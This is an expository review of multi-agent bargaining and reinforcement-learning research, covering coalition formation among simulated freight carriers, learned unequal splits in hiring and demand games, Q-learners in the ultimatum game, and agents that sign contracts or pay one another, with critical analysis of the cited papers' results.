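The worked example fails this condition because the trio earns 0.29 per member, while carriers 1 and 2 earn 0.38 per member as a pair. Okada's later classification of three-agent games gives the exact requirement for a discount factor d, which is that v(123) must be at least 3/(3 − d) times the value of every pair. With d = 0.95, a pair may earn up to 68% of what the trio earns, but carriers 1 and 2 earn 86%.

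Such cases were common in the experiment. A simple bot that always proposed the trio with equal shares chose the correct coalition 62% of the time. In the other 38%, the proposer would have received a larger equal share in a pair. Whenever equal shares are larger in some pair than in the trio, at least two of the three carriers prefer a pair, so Okada's condition must have failed in between 38% and 57% of the cases.

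The theorem also doesn't establish that two partners will share equally. In the majority game, they split the prize 0.7 to 0.3. Near-equal offers are therefore the right benchmark for the carriers only when the condition holds. With d = 0.95, a proposer should then keep about 37% and offer the others 32% each.

Mak and colleagues report the near-equal offers as averages over many cases. Since the depots are symmetrical and the customers random, carrier 1 could offer the other two similar shares on average even if it usually favoured whichever had the more useful customers. The averages therefore do not show how it divided the gain when one partner was worth much more than the other.

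*Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which relied on the same reading of Okada and imposed equal shares. The agents chose only whom to invite and whether to accept. In the worked example, this rule excludes carrier 3 completely if the others play well. Carriers 1 and 2 invite only each other. When carrier 3 proposes the trio, they should refuse the 0.29 each would get, because waiting for a chance to form the pair is worth about 0.37 to each.

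### Why bargaining can miss a split that everyone prefers

Okada gives an example in which agents can choose shares freely and still exclude one of their number. Any two of the three agents can earn 0.9 together, and all three can earn 1. When the agents are very patient, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer keeps 0.6, gives one partner 0.3 and leaves the third agent with nothing. A split of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 would be better for everyone, but the third agent would refuse 0.04 because it can expect 0.3 from a new round. The proposer would then lose its advantage and could expect only 0.3 itself. To include the third agent, the proposer would have to give it 0.3, but its joining adds only 0.1 to the total, so the proposer leaves it out.

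Carrier 3 is in a weaker position than the third agent in that example because it has no good pair to join. Okada's classification covers this case, and the equilibrium depends on how often the other two carriers invite Carrier 3.

- If carriers 1 and 2 always invited carrier 3, it could expect a third of 0.88 in the next round and would refuse anything below 0.28. That is more than the 0.12 it adds, so they would drop it.
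- If they never invited it, it would get something only when it was the proposer, and it would accept about 0.06. That is less than it adds, so they would want to invite it.
- In equilibrium they invite it most of the time, just often enough that it accepts 0.12 and no less. Including it then costs a proposer exactly what it adds.

With d = 0.95, carriers 1 and 2 leave carrier 3 out of about 15% of their proposals, so carrier 3 is outside the coalition in about 10% of all games. When carrier 1 proposes, it pays carrier 2 about 0.35 and keeps 0.41, whether or not it also pays carrier 3 0.12. As the agents become more patient, the chance of exclusion falls towards zero.

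| Outcome in the worked example | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Carrier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with equal shares | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Trio with equal shares | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Trio, better for all than the pair | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Shapley value | 0.457 | 0.342 | 0.082 | 0.88 |
| Expected shares in equilibrium, d = 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.126 | 0.868 |

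Bargaining doesn't reach the split of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.04 because carrier 3 would hold out for 0.12, but the trio usually still forms. Mak and colleagues call it rational for carriers 1 and 2 to object to the trio and form a pair, which is true if the carriers must share equally. If carriers 1 and 2 can offer carrier 3 a smaller share, they have little reason to leave it out, and most of the exclusion in this example comes from the equal-sharing rule.

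Letting the carriers renegotiate could also recover the lost 0.12. Suppose carriers 1 and 2 have already agreed on 0.38 each, this deal stands unless all three accept a new one, and the random-proposer protocol continues. The three then bargain only over the extra 0.12, and each can expect about 0.04 of it. On average, this leads to the split of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.04.

No gains are wasted in that case, but carrier 3 gets only about a third of what it could expect in the original game. Okada proved that repeated renegotiation leads to an efficient outcome but can make the division less equal. Patient agents that foresee a second negotiation have a reason to form a small coalition first and then bargain with the newcomer from a stronger position. The carriers in the experiment could not do this because the game ended with the first agreement.

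### How the researchers scored a coalition

Mak and colleagues define the correct coalition as the one that gives the proposer the largest reward. In the worked example, the correct choice for carrier 1 is the pair, and proposing the trio counts as an error even though it would save more fuel. The pair's plan requires a total distance of 2.59, about 5% more than the trio's 2.47. Treating profitable exclusion as success can therefore conflict with the paper's aim of reducing costs and emissions.

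The definition also doesn't account for whether the other carriers would agree. For carrier 3, the correct choice is the trio, because an equal share of 0.29 is more than the 0.12 it would get in a pair with carrier 1. But carriers 1 and 2 have good reason to refuse, since refusing is worth about 0.35 to each of them. An offer can therefore count as a success for the proposer even if good bargainers would turn it down.

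The score is a reasonable measure of how skilfully an agent serves the proposer, although it doesn't measure how well the group does. The researchers wanted to know whether agents could work out from a map which partners were worth having, and a rule that always includes everyone would not test this. And an agent that represents a company should look after that company's profit.

The agents' 77% success rate is less impressive given that a bot that always proposes the trio scores 62%. If the agents were right whenever the trio was best, they found the right pair in only 39% of the remaining cases. Alternatively, they may have been better at choosing pairs but sometimes left out a partner they should have included. Mak and colleagues do not report how often the agents excluded someone, or how often they did so by mistake, so we can't tell from the score whether the agents exclude partners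 too rarely or too readily.

The researchers probably calculated the average shortfall of 3.9% from gains per member, although the printed formula compares the total gain of the chosen coalition with that of the correct one. A larger coalition never earns less in this game, so a bot that always proposes the trio could not have a positive shortfall under the printed formula, yet the paper reports one of 8%. If the researchers did use gains per member, and if correct choices have no shortfall, a wrong choice left the proposer with an average of about 17% less than the share it could have had.

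Under the equal-sharing rule, agents learned to pick better coalitions largely by learning when to leave a carrier out, which they found difficult. In the earlier version, Mak and colleagues found that agents settled into always proposing the three-carrier coalition and accepting every offer before they had learned to interpret the map. The researchers countered this with a strong reward for trying varied actions. Agents trained with this reward reached a success rate of 79% and a shortfall of 4.2%, averaged over five runs with a discount factor of 0.99.

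### Whether the outcomes are fair

Mak and colleagues conclude that their agents "learn to agree to fair outcomes". Their main evidence is that the agents' rewards tracked the Shapley values over 2,048 test cases, with an R² of 0.76. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 would be a perfect match. They also found that carrier 1 usually had little to contribute when it was outside the coalition.

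The worked example gives this conclusion some support. If the carriers must share equally, the pair's deal is closer to the Shapley value than the trio's. The trio's deal would give carrier 3 more than three times its Shapley value, mostly at carrier 1's expense, while the pair's deal gives carrier 3 only 0.082 less than its Shapley value. An excluded carrier also earns as much as it would have without any collaboration. In the extreme case, a carrier is so remote that it adds nothing to any coalition, so its Shapley value is zero and leaving it out makes nobody worse off.

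Carrier 3 adds little, but its Shapley value is still about 9% of the total gain. The pair's deal gives it nothing and wastes 14% of the gain. If the Shapley value defines fairness, this exclusion is unfair even though carrier 3's share is small. A small payment to carrier 3 would have been closer to that standard and better for everyone.

The R² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the total gain varied widely from case to case. When there is more to share, both the Shapley values and the rewards tend to be larger. If the trio earns 0.9 in one case and 0.09 in another, equal shares would be 0.3 and 0.03. Those shares would rise and fall with the Shapley values even though they ignore what each carrier contributed. The R² of the bot that always shares equally among all three would be a useful comparison, but the paper gives only that bot's success rate and shortfall. Dividing every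 reward by the total gain in its case would also have removed the effect of the varying totals.

The paper appears to have swapped its two error figures. It reports a mean squared error of 0.08 and a mean absolute error of 0.01, which would require at least one reward to be off by 8 or more, while the whole gain in the worked example is 0.88. If the figures were swapped, the agents' rewards differed from the Shapley values by 0.08 on average. Carrier 3's Shapley value in the example is also 0.08, so an error of that size could reduce its reward from a fair share to nothing.

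Exclusion might do more harm in practice than it did in the experiment, where customers were random. A carrier with badly placed customers in one game had new ones in the next, so each agent was sometimes a valuable partner and sometimes not. Real depots stay where they are, and many customers order week after week. A carrier on the edge of the region could be left out of the coalition every day while its competitors' costs fell. Its profit might then drop below what it earned before anyone collaborated, because customers could move to the cheaper carriers. The experiment doesn't include this competition, so it can't test whether exclusion is harmless over the long run.

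A carrier in this position would also have a reason to lie. The agents in both versions saw the true location of every customer. Mak and colleagues leave to future research whether companies could get a better deal by reporting phantom deliveries or misstating their costs. A carrier that invented a customer near a rival's depot might look like a much better partner than it was. Operators of such a system would need to verify carriers' reports before relying on the agents' choice of coalition.

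### What the agents need to remember

Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. A bargaining game can break this assumption if its designers define the state poorly. *Markovian Embeddings for Coalitional Bargaining Games* (Cipolina-Kun, 2023) shows how this happens when agents cannot propose a coalition that others have already rejected.

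Suppose the state contains only the current proposer and the latest proposal. Carriers 2 and 3 have just failed to agree on a pair, and carrier 1 is next to propose. Carrier 1 may propose the pair of carriers 1 and 2 only if no one rejected that pair in an earlier round. The state is the same whether or not someone did, so an agent that sees only this state can't learn the right response to each case.

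Cipolina-Kun's solution is to add the ordered history of proposals and responses to the state. This restores the Markov property, but it makes the state larger, so learning takes more computation. The history can also be summarised in several ways, and the choice can affect what the agents learn.

Cipolina-Kun considers a ban on repeated proposals the most natural version of the game and the quickest way to an agreement. This view is more convincing when agents bargain only over who joins, as in that analysis, than when they also bargain over shares. If carrier 2 rejected an offer of 0.2, a ban on proposing the same pair again would stop carrier 1 from offering 0.35.

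The experiment with freight carriers has no such ban, so its rules do not raise this problem. In the earlier version, agents saw every offer and response since the start of the game, but in the later version they saw only the round number and the current round's offers and responses. This change brings the experiment closer to Okada's stationary equilibrium, but it also rules out retaliation. For example, an agent could not refuse carrier 1's offer to punish it for an attempted exclusion two rounds before.

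## Equally placed bargainers who learn unequal splits

The carrier that lost out in the freight example had badly placed customers, and agent 5 in DeepMind's game had too little weight to win in a pair. Bargainers in identical positions can also end up with very different shares. Each accepts its share because of what it expects the others to do, and that expectation may have arisen by chance.

### A symmetric hiring market

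*Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models a market in which firms and job candidates meet in pairs and bargain over the gain from employing the candidate, a surplus of 1. All candidates are equally skilled, and a coin toss decides who makes the first offer. If the responder refuses, either side may leave and look for a new match. If both stay, the responder makes the next offer, and the surplus shrinks by the discount factor d.

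Kamp and Fish describe the parameter t as the cost of leaving, but their proof multiplies an agent's expected payoff by t. An exit cost of t = 0.1 therefore means that an agent who leaves keeps only a tenth of what it could otherwise expect in the market.

Their Theorem 1 covers one type of firm and two groups of candidates. Let p be the chance that a firm meets someone from group 1, and let w1 and w2 be the firm's expected shares against groups 1 and 2. If t is at most d²/(1 + d), any pair of shares between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium outcome as long as

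w1 and w2 ≤ (1 + d − 2t) / (2(1 − t)),

w1 ≥ (1 − d + 2t(1 − p)w2) / (2(1 − tp)),

w2 ≥ (1 − d + 2tp·w1) / (2(1 − t(1 − p))).

With d = 0.9, t = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a firm's share against either group can be at most 0.94. If firms take 0.9 from group 2, the second condition requires them to take at least 0.1 from group 1, so they can take 0.2. Group 2 then gets 0.1 of the surplus, while group 1, which is identical, gets 0.8. Equal splits for everyone also satisfy the conditions.

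These equilibria are subgame perfect, which means that each agent would be willing to carry out any threat it makes. The following offers produce the two wages.

| Candidate's share | Firm proposes | Candidate proposes | Average | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Group 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A firm expects 0.55 on average, so leaving is worth 0.055 to it. If a group 2 candidate refuses the firm's offer of 0.05, the firm leaves and the candidate is left with 0.01. The threat is credible because the firm would gain nothing by staying. The candidate would offer it only 0.061 in the next round, which is worth 0.055 today.

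When the group 2 candidate proposes, it has to offer the firm 0.85. If it offered 0.5, the firm would refuse and offer the candidate 0.011 in the next round. Because the candidate has no better alternative, it would accept, and the firm's share would be worth 0.89 today.

Group 1 candidates can use the same threat against firms. If a firm offers one of them 0.5 instead of 0.75, the candidate refuses and offers the firm 0.061 in the next round. The firm accepts, and the candidate's share is worth about 0.85 today. The firm would rather have met someone from group 2 but would lose too much by leaving to look for one.

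The right to leave makes this range of outcomes possible. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, where nobody can leave, the only equilibrium gives the first proposer 1/(1 + d), or 0.53 when the discount factor d is 0.9. The cost of leaving and the agents' patience determine how far apart the two wages can be. With d = 0.9 and equal matching odds, the largest possible gap is 0.84 when t = 0.1 and 0.60 when t is at the theorem's limit of about 0.43. With t = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the largest gap is 0.42, because a threat to refuse and wait is weaker when agents lose more from delay.

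No group 2 candidate can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Its low wage is therefore not the kind of exploitation that one agent could end by refusing bad offers. Firms and candidates would have to change their expectations together.

The equilibrium also depends on each firm knowing which group it faces, so that it can make the right opening offer. Kamp and Fish define a group by the strategy its members play, so in practice the groups would also have to differ in some visible way.

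### Learning in a two-player game

Theorem 1 shows that unequal equilibria exist. Kamp and Fish studied how agents might learn one in a simpler game, with two players, a fixed number of rounds and no right to leave. With one round, their game is the ultimatum game. The proposer names the responder's share, the responder sets the lowest share it will accept, and both get nothing if the offer is below that minimum.

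The agents learn by an algorithm called follow-the-regularised-leader. In the version that Kamp and Fish use for their convergence results, it works as follows.

1. The agent starts with one offer or acceptance threshold, chosen from a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It also has a reference point on the same grid.
2. After each game, it works out what every possible choice would have earned against the opponent's actual move.
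3. It adds up these earnings over all games so far, choice by choice.
4. It subtracts a small penalty from every choice except the reference point and plays the choice with the highest total. If several choices tie, it takes the highest offer or threshold.

Suppose the proposer starts by offering 0.5, both reference points are 0.5 and the penalty is 0.05. If the responder's threshold also starts at 0.5, neither ever changes. If the threshold starts at 0.2, the responder accepts the first offer, but the proposer learns that 0.2 would have been enough and offers that next. The responder would have earned 0.5 with any threshold up to 0.5, so it raises its threshold to its reference point, 0.5, and refuses the offer of 0.2.

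After this failure, the proposer goes back to 0.5 and the responder to 0.2. After one more deal at 0.5, an offer of 0.2 has the best total for the proposer. From the fourth game on, the responder gets 0.2 and the proposer 0.8. This agrees with Kamp and Fish's Theorem 4, under which the responder ends up with the lowest of its starting threshold, its reference point and the proposer's starting offer.

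The rule for breaking ties also matters. If both agents start at 0.5 and the responder's reference point is 0.7, every threshold up to 0.5 ties, and choosing the highest keeps the split equal. If the responder chose the lowest instead, its threshold would fall to 0, and the proposer would soon take everything.

In the two-round game, the responder can make a counter-offer. In an example from Kamp and Fish, a firm opens with the same offer of 0.5 to two candidates. On a grid with steps of 1/16, the candidate who starts out willing to accept almost nothing ends up with 0.06, and the one who starts by demanding almost everything ends up with 0.94. In simulations of this game, every pair of starting strategies they tried settled at an equilibrium within 300 games, typically an unequal one.

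These results are a long way from showing that agents would learn the unequal wages of the full market. The simpler game leaves out exit, rematching and the groups themselves. Theorem 5, which covers two rounds, applies only to some starting points. Both convergence theorems concern Nash equilibria, a weaker standard than the one in Theorem 1 because it doesn't require threats to be credible. The agents also see what every alternative would have earned, whereas a real negotiator usually sees only whether the other side accepted.

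Kamp and Fish argue that agents would have reason to use this algorithm because in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. However, their proof of this uses a different form of the penalty and much stronger regularisation than the convergence theorems do, so the two results apply to different learners.

### The demand game

A simpler game helps explain when a whole population can settle on unequal shares. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes a game in which two players simultaneously each claim 3, 5 or 7 out of 10 units. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

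| Own claim | Other claims 3 | Other claims 5 | Other claims 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The game has three equilibria in which each player sticks to one claim: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. A player's best claim depends on what they expect opponents to claim. Claiming 3 always earns 3. Claiming 5 earns more on average if fewer than 40% of opponents claim 7. Claiming 7 earns more on average than claiming 3 only if more than three in seven opponents claim 3.

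When pairs of interchangeable players divide 10 units, 5 is the only claim that everyone can make without conflict or waste. If everyone claims 7, nobody gets anything, and if everyone claims 3, each pair leaves 4 units unused. A rule that one player claims 7 and the other 3 would use all 10 units, but the players have no way to tell who should claim which. O'Connor reports that equal claims are therefore more likely to evolve than unequal ones, and some theorists have used this result to explain norms of justice.

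### How visible markers change the outcome

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated populations playing this game, with possible claims of 30%, 50% and 70%. They paired agents at random. Each agent remembered the claims of its most recent opponents, assumed that the next one would behave like them, and made the claim with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it made a random claim instead.

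When the agents all looked alike, one population of 100 came close to equal sharing within 80 periods. Another population, which started differently, split into agents that claimed 70% and agents that claimed 30%. Individual agents often switched between the two claims, so no lasting classes formed, but many deals failed or left part of the prize unclaimed. The average share was about a quarter of the prize, half of what equal sharing would give. This state lasted for more than a billion periods.

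The researchers then marked half of the agents as dark and half as light. The marker did not affect anyone's abilities, but agents now remembered dark and light opponents separately. Equal sharing within and between the groups was still possible, and one run came close to it. In another run, after 225 periods, agents shared equally within each group, but dark agents claimed 70% from light ones, who settled for 30%.

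The marker solves the problem that kept unequal claims from becoming a convention. In lecture slides, O'Connor (2025) calls such markers symmetry breakers, because both players can use a rule such as "blues get more and oranges get less" to decide what to claim. A light agent that expects a dark agent to claim 70% would get nothing by claiming half, so it claims 30%. Dark agents see light agents claim 30%, so they continue to claim 70%. If about half of all meetings are between groups and every deal succeeds, dark agents average 60% of a prize and light agents 40%.

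A further run produced a more extreme hierarchy. After 260 periods, dark agents claimed the larger share from light agents and shared equally with one another. Light agents settled on no convention among themselves, so they also lost out in their own disputes. As in Kamp and Fish's market, agents were mostly making their best choice given their experience.

In the very long run, a population will spend most of its time at or near equal sharing if memories are long, the population is large relative to the length of memory, and random claims are rare. But reaching equality may take far too long to matter. Axtell and colleagues found that changes from class systems to equality were too rare to study systematically, even with ten agents of each type, a memory of ten opponents and random claims 10% of the time.

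### Q-learners that reach equal splits

Other learners reach equal splits without markers or a built-in preference for fairness. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two agents play the ultimatum game repeatedly. Proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and responders chose a threshold from the same numbers. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Here the situation was the previous game's offer and threshold.

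After each game, an agent updated its estimate for the action it had just taken:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (reward + g × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate a determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The weight g determines how much future games count. This weight resembles a discount factor, but it applies between games and doesn't shrink the prize during bargaining. In the main setting, a was 0.1, g was 0.9, and agents acted at random 1% of the time.

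Most pairs learned to offer and require 0.5. During the first 60,000 or so games, agents dropped choices that often led to failed deals. That left equal splits, low offers that responders accepted, and equal offers to responders that would have taken less. The last combination disappeared because proposers learned that they could offer 0.3 instead.

A responder stuck with 0.3 could then gain by raising its threshold to 0.5. It would lose one game's reward, but if the proposer gave in, it would get 0.5 in every later game. With g = 0.9, accepting 0.3 forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Refusing once and then getting 0.5 forever is worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. Refusing is worth more only if g is above 0.6. This is a rough guide, since the proposer might not give in, but it fits the paper's finding that equal and low splits were about equally common with g = 0.6 and a = 0.12.

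The outcome therefore depends heavily on the learning settings. When g and a were both 0.1, nearly all pairs ended with low offers. When a was 0.9, the agents forgot past experience too quickly to settle reliably on equal splits, even if they gave great weight to the future. Nearly all pairs reached equal splits when the low offer was 0.1, but only about half did when it was 0.45, because responders then had little to gain by holding out.

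Kamp and Fish's learners could not discover the benefit of refusing because their responder treats past offers as fixed and calculates what each threshold would have earned against them. A low threshold never looks worse than a high one by that method. The Q-learner can learn that refusing leads to better offers because its table records what happens after a refusal. It does this without modelling how the other agent learns.

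Even the successful setting leaves some agents with poor splits. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), each agent kept the same role throughout, and about 85% of offers were equal while the rest were low. Zheng and colleagues found that a pair rarely changes its habits once they have formed, so most of the low offers probably come from pairs in which the responder gets 0.3 in almost every game. The responders' average share of 0.47 is close to equal and doesn't reveal those pairs.

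Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding fairness directly. Each agent kept a second table of estimates for a bonus it earned whenever both sides got the same payoff. With a moderate weight on this bonus, proposers always offered 0.5, but responders more often lowered their threshold to 0.3 because they no longer needed to insist on a fair share. The lower threshold would let a new proposer that cared only about its own payoff exploit them. Agents also earned the bonus when a deal failed, because both got nothing. When only the bonus mattered, responders chose thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often, so they refused an equal split about a third of the time.

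The choice of options limits what these experiments can show about fairness. An equal split was the middle of three options, and a threshold of 0.8 failed too often early on to persist. The same process might have favoured 0.4 if that had been the middle option. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that, under some learning settings, identical Q-learners can earn very unequal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating.

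### What pushes learners towards equality or away from it

Role switching evens out what agents earn over time, but it doesn't make individual offers fairer. If everyone offers and accepts 0.3, an agent that proposes half the time averages (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, the same as if every offer were equal. In de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, agents with randomly assigned roles can do well with any offer that enough of them agree on. Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern of equal and low offers whether roles alternated, varied at random or stayed fixed.

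Switching helps only if it changes the position that the convention favours. Firms and candidates in Kamp and Fish's market are equally likely to propose first, but a group 2 candidate stays in group 2 and averages 0.1.

Q-learners need to remember past experience to learn that refusing can benefit them, but in the demand game, long memories preserve whatever pattern has formed. Axtell and colleagues measured how long ten unmarked agents took to move from the conflict-ridden state to equal sharing. The time grew exponentially with memory length and exceeded 100,000 periods when each agent remembered 13 opponents and made a random claim 10% of the time.

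Markers make lasting inequality between groups possible, though not inevitable. If agents in the demand game could no longer see markers, they could not follow a rule that gives dark agents 70% and light agents 30%. Equal sharing would again be the only stable convention, although the population could still get stuck in conflict before reaching it.

**Starting points** matter most when learners have no reason to test a better split. In Kamp and Fish's one-round game, a designer could guarantee an equal split by setting both agents' starting choices and the responder's reference point to 0.5. They point out that such control is unrealistic, because real negotiators may start with different information, experience and degrees of aggression. Agents that trained separately can also fail to reach a deal if they learned different conventions, even if each convention is stable.

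## Agents that can sign contracts or pay one another

The learners described so far could make and refuse offers, but they couldn't commit to later actions or pay a peer to change its behaviour. Researchers have given agents both abilities to help them cooperate. But in two early studies, which used small neural networks in simple games for two or three agents, contracts also let two agents shut out a third, and payments led an agent to keep working at a loss after the payments had stopped.

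### Games in which two agents gain by allying against a third

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) studies three-player games that pay out a fixed total of 1. These are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the others' combined loss.

In the two simplest games, three players simultaneously pick 0 or 1. In Odd One Out, a player whose choice differs from the other two takes the whole prize. In Matching, that player gets nothing and the other two share the prize. If all three make the same choice, each gets 1/3. The payoffs for A, B and C when C always plays 0 are as follows.

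| Choices of A and B | Odd One Out | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A copies C, B differs | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Both differ from C | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

In Matching, A and B do best if both differ from C. However, an agent that differs alone gets nothing, so copying C is safer, and simulated learners ended up copying C and getting 1/3 each. In Odd One Out, A and B could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning. But each has an incentive to differ from C every time, and the learners drifted towards doing that, which gave C everything.

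Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. Given what the third player does, the other two would gain by cooperating, but each has a selfish reason not to. The researchers generated 1,000 random three-player games and found such a dilemma in 54% of them.

They then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and, on each turn, must give one to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, the players with the most chips share the prize of 1. If everyone discards everything, all three tie at zero chips and get 1/3 each. Two players that exchange chips get 1/2 each, but whoever gives first risks getting nothing back.

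Three independent learners soon discarded all their chips and settled for 1/3 each. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another learner's gifts, that learner began to give, and the two shared the prize. The learner could therefore benefit from a reliable partner, but the three learners did not develop the exchange on their own.

### What changed when agents could sign contracts

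Hughes and colleagues added a contract that works as follows.

1. On every turn, each agent may offer a contract. The offer names a partner, an action for the partner and an action that the agent itself promises to take.
2. If two agents' offers match, the contract is binding.
3. The game's software then blocks every action except the promised ones.
4. On the next turn, all agents see which contracts the others offered.

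Each network had a separate output for choosing contracts, trained on the same rewards as its other moves. The agents therefore had to learn for themselves which contracts were worth signing.

The researchers first gave this ability to only two of the three agents. These two consistently shared the prize, so each gained 1/6 compared with the three-way draw, and the third agent fell from 1/3 to nothing. Because the total in a zero-sum game never changes, an alliance that benefits its members must hurt the outsider, so it meets the definition of collusion however fairly the partners treat each other.

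When all three agents could sign contracts, their rewards became erratic as they competed for the two places in an alliance. Over 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

The majority game helps explain this instability. Any two agents can secure the whole prize of 1 between them by giving chips only to each other, because the third must give away or discard all its own chips. Since an agent alone can secure nothing, Gifting is equivalent to the majority game, in which no division is stable.

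Access to contracts also affects whether the same agent is always excluded. If all three agents can sign, different agents may be left out in different games, as in the majority game. If only two can sign, the third is left out every time, and its expected share is zero.

Hughes and colleagues also tested contracts that agents could break. An agent that signed had six turns to keep its promise and otherwise paid a penalty of 1, as much as the whole prize. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and broke most promises, so they would have learned never to sign. To prevent this, the researchers made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents eventually formed alliances in which two agents received 1/2 each and the third received nothing, although they exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts.

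The researchers compare the flow of chips to a country's economic output, which contracts stimulate. The comparison is misleading about welfare because, although more chips changed hands, the prize was still 1 and the contracts only changed who received it.

### Contracts that every agent must accept

Contracts can be more useful in games where cooperation increases the total reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what each action earns.

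Their example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. If a contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator, a lone defector and its partner get −1.5 each. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. Both agents prefer the contract because it leads them to cooperate and get −1 each, instead of defecting and getting −2.

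The researchers proved that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. However, the proposer keeps the entire improvement. In the example, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1, leaving itself with 0 and its partner with −2. The partner would have no reason to refuse, because it would get the same payoff without a contract.

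In experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, learners could choose only the size of a predefined payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reached full cooperation in groups of two, four and eight. The contract had no signing fee and treated everyone alike, so when all cooperated, they benefited equally. The researchers suggest that designers who want fair outcomes should limit what contracts can transfer, although this may reduce the total gain.

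### How an agent can induce a peer to work at a loss

Agents can also pay one another without a contract. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) developed a form of opponent shaping in which each agent learns what payments to send. The recipient updates its behaviour using its game rewards plus the payments it received. The payer then observes the recipient's new behaviour and adjusts its payments to increase its own game reward minus the cost of paying.

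In a game called Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and collect a reward of 10. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, or for moving to the door when nobody is at the lever. Independent learners never cooperated reliably, but agents that could pay each other came close to the best possible total of 9.

An agent that another agent pays has no guarantee that the payments will last. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes how one agent can come to exploit another.

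- The payer makes pulling the lever profitable, and the worker learns to do it almost every time.
- The payer finds that it can pay less without losing the worker's cooperation, so it gradually stops paying.
- The worker now loses 1 in every game, but it rarely tries anything else and so has little opportunity to learn that staying put would be better.

The thesis measures exploitation by comparing an agent's return with what it would have earned as an independent learner:

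exploitation = max(0, return as an independent learner − return when agents can pay each other).

The second return includes any payments received. A positive result means that the agent would have done better on its own.

Chelărescu reduced the prize at the door from 10 to 1.1 to make the effect measurable. The exploitation score compares a worker's result with what independent learners get. With a prize of 10, two independent learners both rush to the door and lose 1 each. An unpaid worker also loses 1, so its exploitation score is zero even though its partner collects 10. With a prize of 1.1, independent learners stay put and get 0, so an unpaid worker's loss of 1 counts as exploitation. The score can therefore miss a very unequal division of the benefits when independent learners also do badly.

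In the modified game, one of two agents trained with Yang and colleagues' method collected the prize while the other kept pulling the lever for no payment. In the original game, Yang and colleagues found that the worker was still being paid at the end of training. They attribute this to the risk that the worker will leave the lever, since agents never stop trying other actions. The size of the prize may explain why the results differ. In the original game, the payer loses 1 instead of gaining 10 if the worker is not at the lever, a difference of 11. In the modified game the difference is only 2.1, so the payer has less reason to keep paying the worker.

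### What happened when agents could refuse payments

Chelărescu tested a simple remedy, an extra action that lets an agent reject incoming payments. The payer still bears the cost of a rejected payment. Chelărescu hoped the payer would learn to offer at least enough to cover the worker's loss. Exploitation fell to zero, but so did cooperation, and both agents ended up staying where they were and earning nothing.

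Letting the worker reject payments doesn't address the main cause of exploitation, which begins when the payments stop. By then the worker has nothing to reject and needs to stop working instead, as an employee on strike would. Rejecting payments can prevent exploitation only by keeping the payer from influencing the worker in the first place.

The test also left little room for a fair deal. The payment has to be at least 1 to cover the worker's cost, and the payer can't afford more than 1.1. With the original prize of 10, many more payments would benefit both. The collapse of cooperation is therefore weak evidence about what a right to refuse would do when there is more to share.

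An agent that pays another to cooperate can lose by doing so. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. In Chelărescu's experiment, the agent that collected apples paid its partner so much to clean that the payer ended with −60 and the cleaner with +100. Independent learners earned 5 each, so the payer's exploitation score was 65, even though the total rose from 10 to 40. If the payer had paid 80 less, both would have had 20, but the cleaner stopped cooperating whenever the payer tried to cut its payments.

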